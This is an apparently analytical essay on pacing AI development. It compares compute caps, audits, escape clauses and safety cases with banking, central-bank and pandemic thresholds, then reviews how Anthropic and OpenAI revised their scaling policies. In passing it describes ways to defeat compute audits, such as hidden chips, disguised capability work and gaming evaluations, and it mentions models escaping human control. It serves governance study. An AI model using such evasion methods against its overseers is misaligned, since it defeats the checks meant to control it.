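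Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss actual capability research, and they care little how the definition classifies work that uses little compute. This seems the right way to err, but researchers whose safety work also makes models more useful would have to compete for compute under the cap, and some of the most valuable safety research may be of this kind. If the distinction proves too hard to enforce, they suggest removing the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development.

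A definition also needs an audit. In the compute logs that Larsen and Dean propose, each entry would show who started the job and which code and data it used. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Every two weeks, the company might publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 exempt projects, meaning those it had not counted as capability research. It would pick these at random, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the exempt compute were really capability research, the chance of at least one such project appearing in a sample of 30 would be 96%. If only 2% were, the chance would be 45%, but some would almost certainly appear over a year of reports. It would be harder for a reader to recognise a disguised project from a description that its owner wrote.

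Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes two ways a company can defeat an audit of its compute use. It can persuade auditors that the compute they see has a harmless purpose, or it can use compute they don't see. Lifland argues that a waiting period needs the same audit, because a restricted model could be running on chips the auditors can't see and helping with research. A company could also do its research with publicly released models, its own or a rival's, and then bring the results inside.

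Larsen and Dean concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic audit. They estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a 15% cap could really be spending 21% on capability research, which is 40% more than the rule allows. That is still two-thirds less than the 64% in their example, so the cap would achieve most of the intended reduction. But the same audit would be too imprecise for a tripwire set to trigger when the share rose from 15% to 18%.

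### Withholding bad news

In September 1994, doctors in the Indian city of Surat reported an outbreak of pneumonic plague. Hundreds of thousands of people fled, and several countries stopped flights from India or restricted its exports, although WHO had not recommended either measure. The outbreak killed about 50 people, and estimates of its economic cost run to around $2 billion.

South African scientists reported a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, to WHO on 24 November 2021. Britain announced a ban on flights from the region the next day, and dozens of countries soon restricted travel from southern Africa. Dutch laboratories then found the variant in samples taken before the South African report. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for having good laboratories.

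A prompt outbreak report helps every other country, but much of the resulting harm falls on the country that makes it. Since 2005 the International Health Regulations have allowed WHO to follow up information from other sources, such as news reports, and ask a government for confirmation, so governments gain less by staying silent. Governments that impose stricter travel limits than WHO recommends must explain why, but WHO can't penalise them. South Africa faced such limits after it reported the Omicron variant in 2021.

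A tripwire that stops only the company that finds a dangerous capability penalizes careful testing, because rivals that tested less can keep working and take the lead. The coordinated pause proposed by Alaga and Schuett would reduce this penalty by also stopping rivals with similar models. A regulator can also require every company to run the same tests on a fixed schedule, so that none gains by avoiding them. It could treat a company that reports a bad result more leniently than one that hides it, but the reporting company would still have to pause. Otherwise, companies could escape the tripwire by reporting a danger.

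### What the remedies cost

Evaluators can keep test questions private so that companies can't train on them. But outsiders then can't judge whether the questions are any good, and a company that runs the test on its own servers may see the questions anyway. Even an independent test may not be fully private. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded its FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems.

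Outside evaluators have less reason than the company to want a low score, but they need enough access to find what the company might miss. Mehta would count an hour of testing through a public connection as a fifth of an hour with full access to the model's internals. Full access also creates a security risk, because each outsider who has it could leak the model or have their account stolen.

Measuring an indicator continuously prevents a company from choosing a favorable date for the measurement. EU banks could calculate one measure of their borrowing from quarter-end figures, while banks in some other countries had to average over every day. Naylor and colleagues cite evidence that the EU banks pulled back from short-term lending markets much more at the end of a quarter. Regulators hesitated to require daily figures everywhere, partly because they mean more reporting. AI companies could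 log compute continuously with little extra effort, but a capability test takes a week or more, so evaluators could instead choose the test date at random and test whatever model the company is using that day.

Using several indicators helps less if the rule averages them. Derivatives make up only 6.67% of a bank's importance score, yet banks cut them by trillions, presumably because they were easy to cut. If an AI rule averaged fifteen test results, a company could lower the average by doing badly on whichever test mattered least to its business. A separate threshold for each indicator prevents this but causes more false alarms. A minimum value also helps when a company supplies one of the inputs. Mehta would set a minimum for the estimated reach of any highly capable model, so that a company can't reduce its risk score to almost nothing by promising to keep the model isolated.

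Penalties have to be large relative to the gain. If a false report saves a company $2 billion by avoiding a pause, and auditors catch 40% of false reports, a fine must exceed $5 billion to deter it. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Larsen and Dean would start with disclosures under that law, then move them into financial reports or another channel with real liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully, to avoid being caught in a lie. Penalties work best against false records, such as a report that omits a data centre. They would do little about optimistic estimates like those German banks made, because a court would struggle to prove that anyone had cheated.

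### Moving and secret thresholds

A company can't aim for a point just below the threshold if it doesn't know where the threshold is. Regulators could therefore keep the threshold secret, or move it while a model is in training. The US Federal Reserve did something similar with its stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession and help set their capital requirements. It kept important details of its stress-test models private, partly so that banks couldn't buy more of the assets whose risks the models underestimated. Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that banks had no fair way to challenge requirements based on hidden models. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the models, over the objections of one of its governors, Michael Barr.

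Keeping the threshold secret would be harder to defend for an AI pause. A company ordered to stop couldn't show that the order was a mistake, and its competitors' governments couldn't tell whether the regulator was applying the same threshold to everyone. The threshold also wouldn't stay secret for long. If the regulator allows a model that scores 172 on a capability index and stops one that scores 178, every company knows the threshold to within 6 points.

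Keeping the details of the test secret can provide most of the protection against gaming. Examination boards publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep the questions secret until the day of the exam. AI evaluators could likewise publish the indicator, the threshold and the response, but keep the questions and test dates private. They could release old questions later so that critics can check them. If the threshold has to move, regulators can publish the formula for changing it in advance. Companies could then calculate the new threshold and aim just below it, so the response should increase gradually as a model approaches the threshold.

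## Fixed rules or judgement

The designer of a tripwire has to decide how much freedom to leave the people in charge when a reading crosses the threshold. If they can ignore the reading, it may achieve nothing, but if they can't, they will have to order a pause even when they have good reason to think it a mistake.

Suppose a pause costs 10 and averts an expected loss of 15. A government planning a year ahead would choose it. When the time comes to pause, the cost is immediate and the loss is still in the future, while investors, customers and rival countries all press the government to carry on. If it counts future losses at 60% of their size, the pause seems to avert a loss of only 9, which is less than the cost of 10. The government therefore doesn't pause, even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

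The decision-maker in this example is short-sighted, but Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that plans can fail even when policymakers weigh the future correctly, because other people predict what they will do. Suppose a government would prefer nobody to live on a flood plain, but once houses are there, dams to protect them are worth the expense. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense of both.

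The same thing could happen with AI. If companies expect the government to back down, they will sign long contracts for chips and electricity, and their customers will rebuild their businesses around the next model. By the time the indicator reaches the threshold, the pause might cost 20 instead of 10, and even a far-sighted official would refuse to order it. A rule that companies expect the government to enforce lowers the cost of the pause because they prepare for it.

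### Rules with a way out

A rule is limited by what its designer can foresee. A pause that causes a loss of 10 is worth ordering to avoid an expected loss of 15, but not if someone invents a safeguard that reduces the expected loss to 5. An automatic tripwire would still impose the pause. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same conduct in all circumstances, such as never paying for flood relief, from rules that vary the response with circumstances. A tripwire is the second kind, so its designer can write some exceptions in advance, but nobody can list every circumstance.

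One solution is to let the decider override the rule but attach a deterrent, such as a public hearing, a vote in parliament or the loss of a job. Suppose the deterrent counts as a loss of 4 to the decider. In the example, the decider now compares a loss of 10 from pausing with 9 + 4 = 13 from overriding, and goes ahead with the pause. If the new safeguard has reduced the averted loss to 5, which the decider counts as 3, the loss from overriding is only 3 + 4 = 7, and the decider rightly overrides the rule.

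More generally, if the pause costs C, the decider counts future losses at a fraction b, and overriding the rule carries a penalty K, the decider pauses when the averted loss is greater than (C − K) / b. If C is 10 and b is 0.6, a decider who faces no penalty pauses only when the loss exceeds 16.7. A penalty of 4 lowers that threshold to 10, the cost of the pause, and with a penalty of 10 the decider never overrides the rule. The best penalty is (1 − b) × C, so it should rise with the cost of the pause and the pressure on the decider. Nobody can measure b, but a roughly correct penalty is still better than none.

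Economists developed a similar idea for central banks. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. It keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but using that power would damage it politically. In ordinary times, the prospect of this damage protects the banker. In an extreme crisis, the government would accept the damage, and the banker, knowing this, gives in to avoid dismissal.

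An escape clause can also cause the kind of emergency it was written for. If a government is allowed to abandon a fixed exchange rate under stress, investors who expect it to do so will sell the currency. The government must then raise interest rates to defend the currency, which may cause enough stress to justify abandoning the fixed rate. Similarly, AI companies that expect an exemption from a pause could make themselves too important to stop.

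A company that wants an exemption usually knows more about its models than the regulator does. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) studies how to regulate a better-informed party that always wants to go further than it should. Its solution is a threshold with an escape clause. The company may do what it likes below the threshold, but to go above it, the company must ask for an audit and may then do only as much as the audit justifies.

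Suppose a company wants to use 30 more units of compute for research than would be safe, and the threshold is 100 units. If 90 units are safe, the company would like 120 but settles for 100, because an audit would limit it to 90. If 150 units are safe, it asks for an audit, since 150 is closer than 100 to the 180 it wants. If we ignore what the audit costs the company, only companies that can safely exceed the threshold ask for one. The rule isn't perfect, because a company that could safely use 60 units will use 90 without an audit.

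Halac and Yared proved that this arrangement is best when audits are cheap enough. When audits cost more, it can be better to audit only the middle of the range, but then the regulator must sometimes stick to decisions it knows are inefficient. If the regulator can't commit to that, a threshold with an escape clause is best whenever auditing is worthwhile. Their main results assume that an audit reveals the truth perfectly, which is reasonable for a government's spending needs but not yet for the dangers of an AI model.

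Germany tightened the escape clause in its limit on government borrowing after 2010. The old clause allowed extra borrowing to correct a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could describe almost any recession. The new one requires a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control, a vote in parliament and a repayment plan. It was strong enough to stop a government in November 2023, when the Federal Constitutional Court blocked an attempt to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. By contrast, France and Germany abandoned the European Union's deficit limits in 2003 when they found them inconvenient, as Halac and Yared (2014) recall.

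### How officials used the capital buffer

The Basel Committee chose guided discretion for the countercyclical capital buffer. Officials had to start from the credit-to-GDP gap and explain their decisions, but they did not have to follow the buffer formula.

By the end of 2019, about a dozen countries and territories had raised the buffer above zero, most of them in Europe. Norway and Sweden had reached 2.5%. Germany and Belgium had announced increases for July 2020 but cancelled them in March when the pandemic arrived, so their banks never had to meet the higher requirement.

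| Place | Credit-to-GDP gap | What officials did before the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Above 10 points for years | Raised the buffer in steps to 2.5%, then cut it to 2% in October 2019 |
| China | About 30 points in early 2016 | Set no buffer; created a framework for one in September 2020, at a rate of zero |
| Canada | Above 10 points in 2016 | Left the buffer at zero, but had a separate one for its six largest banks |
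| United Kingdom | Well below zero in 2018 | Raised the buffer to 1% anyway |
| United States | Below zero in 2019 | Left the buffer at zero |

China and Canada left the buffer at zero when the formula gave the maximum. Neither had a general banking crisis in the next three years, the period the BIS economists used to check whether a signal was correct, so officials may have judged well or been lucky. British officials set a buffer when the formula gave zero. Credit had grown so quickly before 2008 that the trend was still far above the actual ratio a decade later, and under a strict rule the Bank of England would have had no buffer to release in March 2020.

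The Federal Reserve published its framework for the buffer in 2016 and kept the rate at zero at every review. In March 2019 Lael Brainard, one of its governors, cast the only vote against zero, arguing that large banks should build up capital while profits were strong. The other governors could point out that the gap was negative and that annual stress tests already made large banks hold extra capital. Keeping the rate at zero followed the guide, but it left the United States with no buffer to release a year later.

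Who makes the decision seems to affect whether the buffer gets used. Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, compared 58 countries, many of which had set up multi-agency committees to watch for financial risks. Countries were more likely to use the buffer if their committee had stronger powers and fewer member agencies. Their use of it was also more closely tied to credit growth, which suggests that these committees were reacting to risk and not just raising requirements whenever they could.

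The published version of the study, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2022), counts a committee as strong if it has its own policy tools and a voting procedure. Most countries had no such committee. The buffer was even more likely to rise where the committee or the finance ministry could set it directly. In slides on an earlier draft, Edge and Liang (2019) reported that they did not find this pattern for central banks, although international organisations often recommend giving central banks the main role.

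These are correlations, and a country that worries about credit booms may both create a strong committee and raise its buffer. But a strong committee could plausibly make action more likely, because a vote makes each member accountable for the decision, while a committee that can only discuss risks lets each agency wait for another to act. An AI pause that needs the agreement of several agencies, none of which has the power to order it, would have the same weakness.

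### A buffer that starts above zero

The pandemic was a shock that no measure of credit could have predicted, and most countries entered it with little or no buffer to release. Regulators responded by adopting a positive neutral rate, which requires banks to hold some buffer even when risks look ordinary. Officials can then raise the buffer in a boom or cut it in a crisis.

The Bank of England had already decided on a neutral rate of 2% in December 2019, and planned to lower other capital requirements in return. Its actual rate reached 2% in July 2023, and Sweden's did at about the same time. Australia adopted a default of 1% in 2023, and the Netherlands reached 2% in 2024. Spain scheduled its rate to reach 1% in autumn 2026, and Poland scheduled its rate to reach 2% that same season. The Basel Committee supports the practice but leaves it to each country. To simplify the rules further, the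 European Central Bank proposed in December 2025 to merge the buffer with others into a single one that authorities could release in bad times.

A neutral rate makes hesitation less dangerous. Officials who can't agree that a boom has begun leave the buffer at 2% instead of zero. The drawback is that banks carry the extra capital every year, including the many when nothing goes wrong. Amodei's waiting period would give AI regulators the same protection, because the initial delay would still apply if they couldn't agree to lengthen it.

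### Prompt corrective action

In the 1980s American supervisors let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover. Many of the institutions took bigger risks, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls.

| Tier | Capital | What the law requires |
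|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% of risk-weighted assets | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, and supervisors limit its growth and payouts |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Supervisors impose stronger measures, such as a sale of shares, a merger or new managers |
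| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Supervisors close the bank or take control of it within 90 days, unless they document that another course is better |

A bank must also meet other capital ratios, and its worst ratio determines its tier. Supervisors have some choice of measures in the middle tiers but very little at the bottom.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed prompt corrective action in 2011. Since 2008, every bank that had gone through the process for lack of capital and then failed had caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never entered the process. The office found that problems with a bank's loans or management usually appeared well before its capital fell, and recommended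 that regulators consider additional triggers. Most of the regulators and other experts it consulted still thought the system useful, because it encouraged banks to raise capital and helped supervisors close failing ones in an orderly way.

Some of the largest bank failures barely triggered the capital tiers. Washington Mutual was well capitalised on paper when regulators closed it in September 2008, after customers had withdrawn $16.7 billion in ten days. The law required supervisors to act when a bank's capital figure was low, but they could still use judgement in deciding which figures to accept. IndyMac, a Californian savings bank, failed in July 2008. In May its supervisor had let it count $18 million from its parent company as if the money had arrived by the end of March, which kept the bank in the top tier.

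### The Credit Suisse bonds

Credit Suisse had sold bonds that were supposed to absorb losses automatically. If its core capital fell below a set share of its risk-weighted assets, 7% for some of the bonds, the bank would no longer have to repay them. At the end of 2022 its core capital was 14.1% of those assets. But customers had withdrawn more than 110 billion Swiss francs in the previous three months, and another run began in March 2023.

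On 19 March the Swiss authorities arranged the sale of Credit Suisse to UBS, the country's other big bank. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered Credit Suisse to write off about 16 billion francs of the bonds. It relied on a clause in the contracts about extraordinary government support, and on an emergency ordinance the government had issued that day. Shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, received about 3 billion francs.

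In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the write-off was unlawful. It found that Credit Suisse had still met its capital requirements, that the conditions in the contracts had not been fulfilled, and that the ordinance lacked a sufficient constitutional basis. The court left open whether the bondholders would get their money back. FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court.

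The numerical trigger failed because it measured capital, while the bank was failing from a loss of confidence. Officials acted on other grounds, which they had to put together over a weekend. A government with an AI tripwire would probably do the same if a model turned out to be dangerous while every indicator was below its threshold. It would be in a stronger position if the law already set out the other grounds for a halt, who may order one and how a company can appeal.

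### Safety assessments or compute caps

People who want to slow AI development disagree about how far to rely on judgement. In Amodei's proposed legislation, a company would assess the risks, including those from poor security and monitoring, each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would also test the models, and the government could block any that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much compute companies use for capability research and which models they may use for it, without waiting for anyone to find a particular model dangerous.

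Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives the AI Futures Project's objections to pacing AI development by safety cases. A safety case is a company's argument that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company must halt until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover's main worry is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model that is capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on personal judgement while everyone around them wanted to continue, so they would probably certify dangerous models and the company would carry on as before.

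This is the decider from the beginning of the section, who counts future losses at 60%. Halac and Yared's escape clause also stops working in this case. If the audit can't distinguish a company that is safe at 150 units from one that is safe at 90, both have a reason to ask to use the clause.

Westover also argues that assessments would come too late even if they always predicted correctly whether a particular use of a model would do direct harm. A company that relied on them could stop just short of danger, and others could then steal its methods and take the last step themselves. This objection is weaker against Amodei's version than against a rule that considers only how a model will be used, because Amodei's assessments cover security and would begin before training. The related point about credibility is stronger. Rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop once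 things become dangerous, but they can see when a company has already slowed down. And if the halt comes as a surprise, governments may have too little time to negotiate an international agreement.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, similarly argues that a promise to pause if others do obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies seldom do. Irving suggests that one company stop first, on terms that suit its own organisation, move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The company would then need evidence to restart rather than to stop, so hesitating would prolong the pause.

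As a stopgap, Westover suggests several simple limits. A company might be barred from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or any model made after January 2026. Or it might have to limit its research compute to zero, or to 10% of the total compute it had at the end of 2026. Unlike Larsen and Dean's 15% share, the 10% limit would not rise as the company bought more chips. If total compute grew by 180% a year, the limit would fall to 3.6% of the total after one year and 1.3% after two.

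A cap is easier to enforce than a safety case, but companies can game it too. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a limit on how low a model's pretraining loss can go. A developer could stay within the limit by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, because such a model would be worse at predicting ordinary text and so have a higher loss. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it at least refers to a number.

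The main weakness of a cap is that it does not account for how dangerous a model is. A company with excellent safeguards gets the same allowance as a careless one, and either could build a dangerous model within it. Lifland and colleagues accept this, and think their ceiling on risk would be the best system if assessors could run it competently. Westover also wants governments to judge the right speed from all the evidence once a science of risk assessment exists. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether assessors are good enough now.

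In Gan's economic model, fixing the shares of compute before anyone knows how well safety research will work is only slightly worse than waiting to find out, unless safety work also advances capability. A lot of real safety work probably does, so the result only modestly supports fixing a cap early. Gan also tested only rules that keep the shares constant.

A compute cap keeps slowing research even when auditors are under pressure, the evidence is unclear, or officials would rather wait another quarter, as bank regulators often did with the capital buffer. An assessment guards against relying on a misleading measure, as happened at Credit Suisse and Washington Mutual, where capital ratios looked healthy while the banks were collapsing. Assessments can also spare a company from stopping harmless work, although Westover admits that they might instead make companies pause for too long.

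A fixed rule can be combined with judgement that can tighten it but can't easily loosen it. A cap or a waiting period would apply to every company by default. Assessors could tighten it for a particular model on grounds listed in the law. Loosening it would require a recorded vote and an audit that the company could fail. Lifland and colleagues suggest a variant in which the government measures capabilities, perhaps with the ECI, and adjusts the compute shares accordingly.

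Liability would cover some of what the rule misses. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but both think liability alone is not enough. Liability gives a company that is within its compute cap a reason to hold back a model its own staff consider dangerous, as long as the possible harm is small enough for the company to pay for. The government still needs the power to block a model beforehand if it could cause a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it.

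## Thresholds that were changed as they came near

People who dislike what a rule requires can change the threshold, or what happens when a reading crosses it, instead of breaking the rule or asking for an exemption. Sometimes they should, because the threshold may rest on a failed forecast or on an indicator that no longer tracks the danger. But someone who only wants to avoid the response will give the same reasons. Two central banks, two health agencies and two AI companies have made such changes, most of them when they knew the reading was close.

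### Unemployment thresholds at two central banks

By August 2013 the Bank of England had kept its interest rate at 0.5% for more than four years, and it wanted households and businesses to borrow and spend without fear of an early increase. Mark Carney, its new governor, announced that the Monetary Policy Committee did not intend to raise the rate before unemployment fell to 7%. The promise would lapse sooner if the committee expected inflation of 2.5% or more 18 to 24 months ahead, if people's expectations of inflation rose too far, or if low rates threatened financial stability in a way that regulators couldn't contain. Carney stressed that 7% was a threshold and not a trigger, meaning that the committee would reconsider the rate when unemployment reached that level but might leave it unchanged.

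Unemployment was 7.8%, and the Bank's forecast implied that it would take about three years to fall to 7%. Official figures published in January 2014 put it at 7.1% for the three months to November. It had fallen about five times as fast as the Bank expected. Output per worker was barely growing, so employers needed more workers to meet rising demand.

On 12 February the Bank replaced the threshold. The committee now estimated that the economy had spare capacity worth 1% to 1.5% of GDP, and it wanted to use up more of this before raising the rate. It would judge progress from a range of indicators, and no single number would prompt a decision. Two months later the published unemployment rate fell to 6.9%.

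Critics complained that the Bank had told borrowers to watch one number, then switched to many within six months. In June, after Carney had hinted that interest rates could rise sooner than markets expected, the MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an unreliable boyfriend, hot one day and cold the next. But the decision to wait looks good in hindsight. Inflation fell to about zero in 2015, and the Bank didn't raise its rate until November 2017, when unemployment was 4.3%.

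There was separate evidence that the Bank's indicator had stopped working, which matters because officials can always make that claim. Pay was growing by only about 1% a year, and it would have grown faster if employers had been running out of workers. The Bank's mistake was to choose an indicator whose meaning depended on productivity, which it had forecast badly.

The US Federal Reserve had made a similar promise in December 2012, with an unemployment threshold of 6.5%. A year later, with unemployment at 7%, it added that it would probably keep rates low until well after unemployment fell below the threshold. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, it dropped the threshold. Narayana Kocherlakota, who cast the only vote against the change, thought the new wording would weaken the Fed's credibility on inflation and add to uncertainty. The Fed first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment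 was 5%. It handled the change a little better than the Bank of England because it told people what it would do at the threshold while unemployment was still half a point above it.

### WHO's definition of a pandemic

In 2009, WHO's formal alert system for pandemic influenza had six phases, which depended on how far a new virus had spread and not on how many people it killed. Until May of that year, however, a page on WHO's website said that an influenza pandemic involved "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO had spent about two years revising the phases and published the new version in April 2009, just as a new H1N1 influenza virus came to light in Mexico and the United States. Phase 5 required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region. Phase 6, a pandemic, also required such outbreaks in at least one country in another region.

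On 4 May, when WHO had counted about 1,000 confirmed cases from some 20 countries, a CNN reporter asked how a fairly mild virus could fit the description on WHO's website. WHO removed the words about deaths and illness and said they had been a mistake.

A lot of money depended on the definition, because several governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when WHO declared phase 6. At WHO's annual assembly later that month, Britain, Japan and other countries urged it to take severity into account before declaring a pandemic. WHO officials said they would consider this, although Japan already had hundreds of cases. WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June, after the virus had spread widely in Australia, and described the pandemic as moderate. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated about 6 million people.

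The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO in 2010 of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money, and criticised the change of definition. Some critics suspected that WHO had removed severity from the definition to help vaccine makers. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that scientists who helped write earlier WHO advice on influenza drugs had taken fees from companies that sold those drugs.

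In 2011, a committee of outside experts led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reported that it had found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for describing pandemics inconsistently, using needlessly complex phases, and lacking a good measure of severity. It also thought WHO had been too slow to admit that some of the suspicion was reasonable. Peter Doshi, a researcher who studied the dispute, argued that WHO had never formally defined pandemic influenza, only the phases.

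The review's conclusion is persuasive because the phases that determined the declaration didn't mention severity before or after the revision, and WHO had prepared the revision before anyone knew about the virus. The website edit didn't change when the declaration was due, but it caused most of the damage because WHO made it without notice during an outbreak. In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four and told countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments.

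### The CDC's community levels

From July 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised everyone to wear masks indoors in counties where transmission of COVID-19 was "substantial" or "high". Transmission was high if a county had at least 100 new cases per 100,000 people in a week or if at least 10% of tests were positive. It was substantial if a county had at least 50 new cases per 100,000 people in a week or if at least 8% of tests were positive.

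On 25 February 2022 the CDC introduced new levels for the public, which gave more weight to hospital admissions and bed use. A county with fewer than 200 weekly cases per 100,000 was now rated high only if it had at least 20 new COVID-19 admissions per 100,000 or if COVID-19 patients filled at least 15% of its hospital beds. For a county with 200 cases or more, the thresholds were 10 admissions or 10% of beds. The CDC recommended masks for everyone only at the high level.

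| Weekly readings in a county (cases and admissions per 100,000 people) | Old rating | New rating |
|---|---|---|
| 150 cases, 6 admissions, 5% of beds | High | Low |
| 250 cases, 8 admissions, 6% of beds | High | Medium |
| 250 cases, 12 admissions, 6% of beds | High | High |
| 90 cases, 7% of tests positive, 22 admissions, 12% of beds | Substantial | High |

The share of counties rated high fell from about 95% to 37% in a day. Roughly 1,900 counties left the top category although nothing about their epidemics had changed.

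The CDC explained that vaccination and earlier infections now protected most people from severe illness, so the same number of cases led to fewer hospital admissions. Home tests, whose results rarely reached health offices, had also made case counts less reliable. The CDC had found that the new measures better predicted deaths and intensive care use three weeks ahead. Critics replied that a county that waited for admissions to rise would act too late, and that the new advice left people with weak immune systems to protect themselves. Some suspected a political motive. Cases had fallen by about nine-tenths since January, several Democratic governors had already announced the end of their mask mandates, and President Biden was to address Congress four days later.

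Both accounts may be true. The stated reasons were good, and the last row of the table shows that the new system could be stricter than the old one. The CDC also kept the old transmission levels for hospitals and nursing homes, where an infection was most dangerous. But nearly all the counties that changed category moved down, and the agency could see this before it chose the thresholds.

In July 2022 Los Angeles County reached the high level on the CDC's new scale and planned to require masks if it stayed there for two weeks. Admissions then fell, and the county dropped the plan the day before it was due to start. Most other places that reached the high level that summer left masks to individual choice, so the official level had less effect on what people did than one would expect from the CDC's careful definitions.

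### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in its outside assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that the policy paired levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards for the next level in place before a model reached that level. GovAI credits company frameworks like this one with providing a foundation for California's and New York's AI laws and the EU's AI Act.

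The first model to need the third set of safeguards was Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. Anthropic had revised the policy twice that spring. In March it added a threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons and split its threshold for AI research into two. The second revision took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. After it, the security standard in the third set no longer covered theft of a model by employees who have, or can get, access to the systems that handle its weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing what changed, but the revision reduced the work needed to comply, and the risk from insiders was already known.

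Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made a much larger change. According to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety, and adopted more flexible responses instead. By then, Anthropic could no longer use automated tests to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the next threshold for AI research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company would no longer bind itself in advance.

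Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on disclosure instead. It contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and regular risk reports, with rules for outside reviewers. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if the company itself judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

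Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop if-then commitments and now worked at Anthropic, supported the change, arguing that specific commitments had been the wrong strategy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal defence published the same day, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

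That defence works better against the charge of breaking a contract than against the charge of misleading people. Anyone writing an escape clause that depends on rivals also has to specify what those rivals must fail to do. In February 2026 OpenAI's framework still required the company to halt at its highest threshold, so one of Anthropic's main rivals did have a comparable promise, at least on paper. Chris Painter of METR raised a separate concern, telling *TIME* that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

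Anthropic's behaviour since then partly supports its stated reason. If unilateral promises fail because rivals don't follow, the remedy is a rule for everyone, which Amodei has proposed. But the policy has become harder to keep track of. Anthropic issued four versions in the first 29 months, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The 26 May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

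On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, a doubling of the pace of progress. The speed-up can be either observed or expected, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had been seen to do. A company trying to avoid the threshold would have waited for proof, which METR's imprecise estimate allowed.

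However, the declaration did not oblige Anthropic to stop training, because version 3 had removed the pause. The company did slow down that autumn through its 14-day waiting period and six-week delay to pretraining, but Amodei presented its measures as voluntary first steps towards his proposed legislation. It is easier to admit crossing a threshold when crossing it has few consequences. Under the 2023 pledge, the same admission could have halted the company's main work, and nobody can know whether Anthropic would have made it.

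### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or below. It could also act on a forecast, as in a worked example where a new prompting technique leads OpenAI's staff to predict that a model will become critical for cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training that model until safeguards bring the risk down to high.

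OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) replaced the ratings of remaining risk with a judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. Its new rule for a model that reached Critical required OpenAI to halt further development until it had *specified* safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The model would also need adequate safeguards during development, but OpenAI had not yet written the standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

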